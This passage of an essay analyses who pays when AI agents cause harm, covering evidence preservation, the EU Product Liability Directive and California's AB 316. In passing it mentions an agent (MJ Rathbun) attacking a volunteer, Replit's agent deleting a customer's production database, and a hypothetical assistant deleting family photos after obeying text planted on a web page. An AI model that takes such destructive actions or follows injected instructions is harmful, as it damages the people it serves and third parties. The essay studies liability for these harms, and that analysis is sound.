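OpenAI was still relying on the sample of 20 million chats in October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in it. If the sample were representative, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 such outputs, so OpenAI could cite the low rate and the publishers could cite the large total. If OpenAI's deletions had removed relevant chats disproportionately, the rate would be too low.

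A random sample of logs can help show how often a model reproduces articles, but it is almost useless for investigating one agent's harmful act. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI ordinarily retains tens of billions of logs. A sample of 20 million therefore has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of including any particular conversation, and de-identification would make that conversation hard to recognise. A victim's lawyer should immediately ask the provider to preserve records for the specific account and dates, because a court order may come too late. The May 2025 preservation order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, while standard API retention was only 30 days.

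Destroying evidence can also count against the party that did it. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can remedy the harm when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable. MJ Rathbun's operator reportedly deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. If the operator were sued, the effect of the deletion would depend on why they did it and whether they should have expected a lawsuit at the time.

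### The EU's new product liability rules

A victim who cannot get the records may still win if the law requires less proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Agents already on the market by then generally stay under the old rules. A correction published in May set this date, and some older summaries give 9 December instead.

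The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Once the facts make a claim plausible, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

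If a home assistant deletes a family's photographs after reading a web page, the family may not know whether the page contained planted text or the model made a mistake. Either way, an assistant that deletes photographs during ordinary use looks defective. If a defect helped an attack succeed, the attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the family. The manufacturer would still want to know what caused the deletion, since it may be able to recover money from the attacker or from the company that supplied the model.

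The directive leaves out many of the harms that agents cause. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A firm whose client list went to a stranger could not claim under it, and neither could the customer whose production database Replit's agent deleted. Harm to reputation or privacy does not qualify by itself, so Shambaugh would have needed something like a medically recognised psychological injury to claim.

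The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could exclude an agent that a hobbyist builds on such software. It usually doesn't cover operators either, because they use the product rather than make it. But according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Changing the agent's tone in SOUL.md probably would not be a substantial modification, but giving it new tools and removing its approval step might be. Courts will have to decide which changes count.

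The disclosure duty is also limited to evidence that the defendant has, so a manufacturer cannot disclose a context that only the operator logged. A manufacturer that kept no logs may also have nothing to disclose, although omitting a logging function that EU law requires can support a presumption of defect.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. If California law governed a claim against MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator could not escape liability by proving that the agent acted autonomously, which Shambaugh considers the most probable explanation.

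The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, and AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The claimant still has to prove a recognised civil wrong, and defendants can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. An operator might therefore use much the same facts to argue instead that nobody could have expected an agent that fixes code to attack a volunteer. SOUL.md would be important evidence against that argument, because its instructions to push back and not to stand down made a hostile reply easier to foresee.

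Defendants can also argue that someone else was partly at fault, according to the legislation tracker AGORA. An operator can blame the model's provider or an attacker, but has to prove that party's fault. If the probability of injection is 49% on the evidence, the operator can't shift any of the blame to the attacker.

The division of fault can affect how much compensation the victim receives. In California, defendants generally pay only their own share of non-economic damages, which include emotional distress and injury to reputation. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 for injury to reputation and finds an unidentified attacker 60% at fault. The victim might then collect only $40,000 from the operator. But the victim can usually recover the full amount of economic losses, such as lost income, from any liable defendant.

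The table shows how the source affects a claim under each law, assuming that the directive covers the type of damage.

| Source | EU directive | California |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's order | The manufacturer is liable only if a defect contributed | The operator has no autonomy defence and little prospect of shifting blame |
| Model's mistake | The manufacturer is liable if the mistake reveals a defect | The operator cannot plead autonomy but can try to prove the provider's fault |
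| Planted text | The manufacturer is liable in full if a defect contributed | The operator and provider can try to prove the attacker's fault |

### Whether operators should pay whatever the source

Neither law makes the operator liable for every harm. A stricter rule could require operators to compensate victims whether the cause was an order, a model fault or planted text. The main argument for it is that victims would struggle to find out the cause. Operators choose to run the agent, decide what it can access and usually hold the only full log. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, even without having ordered it, and a company that saves money by using an agent could bear a similar risk.

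Such a rule would also change what operators have reason to record. If operators pay only when someone proves that they gave the order, a log can mainly hurt them, but if they pay in every case, it becomes their best way to recover money from a provider or an attacker.

The objection to holding operators liable is that they would pay for faults they can't see or repair. A small business cannot retrain a model, and its contract may limit what it can recover from the provider. The provider, who could fix the fault for every customer, would then have less reason to do so. Attackers are often impossible to find or unable to pay, so the operator would usually pay for the harm they cause too. Some people who run useful agents as a hobby would probably stop, or run them anonymously. No such rule would solve Shambaugh's problem, because he knew the operator only through an unsigned statement.

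The case for operator liability is strongest when the operator's own choices made the harm possible, such as giving an issue-sorting agent credentials it did not need. It is weaker when a reasonably restricted agent fails because of a hidden fault in the model. The EU directive's approach seems better for such cases because it makes the manufacturer pay without requiring the victim to prove carelessness. But the directive covers so few of the harms agents cause that most victims will still depend on ordinary claims against the operator or provider.

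Courts that divide damages between the operator, the provider and the attacker will need more than a causal test. Replays might show that the agent would not have sent an e-mail if the text had not been planted, if the model had not obeyed it, or if the operator had not allowed unsupervised e-mail. The court still has to decide how much each party should have done to prevent it.
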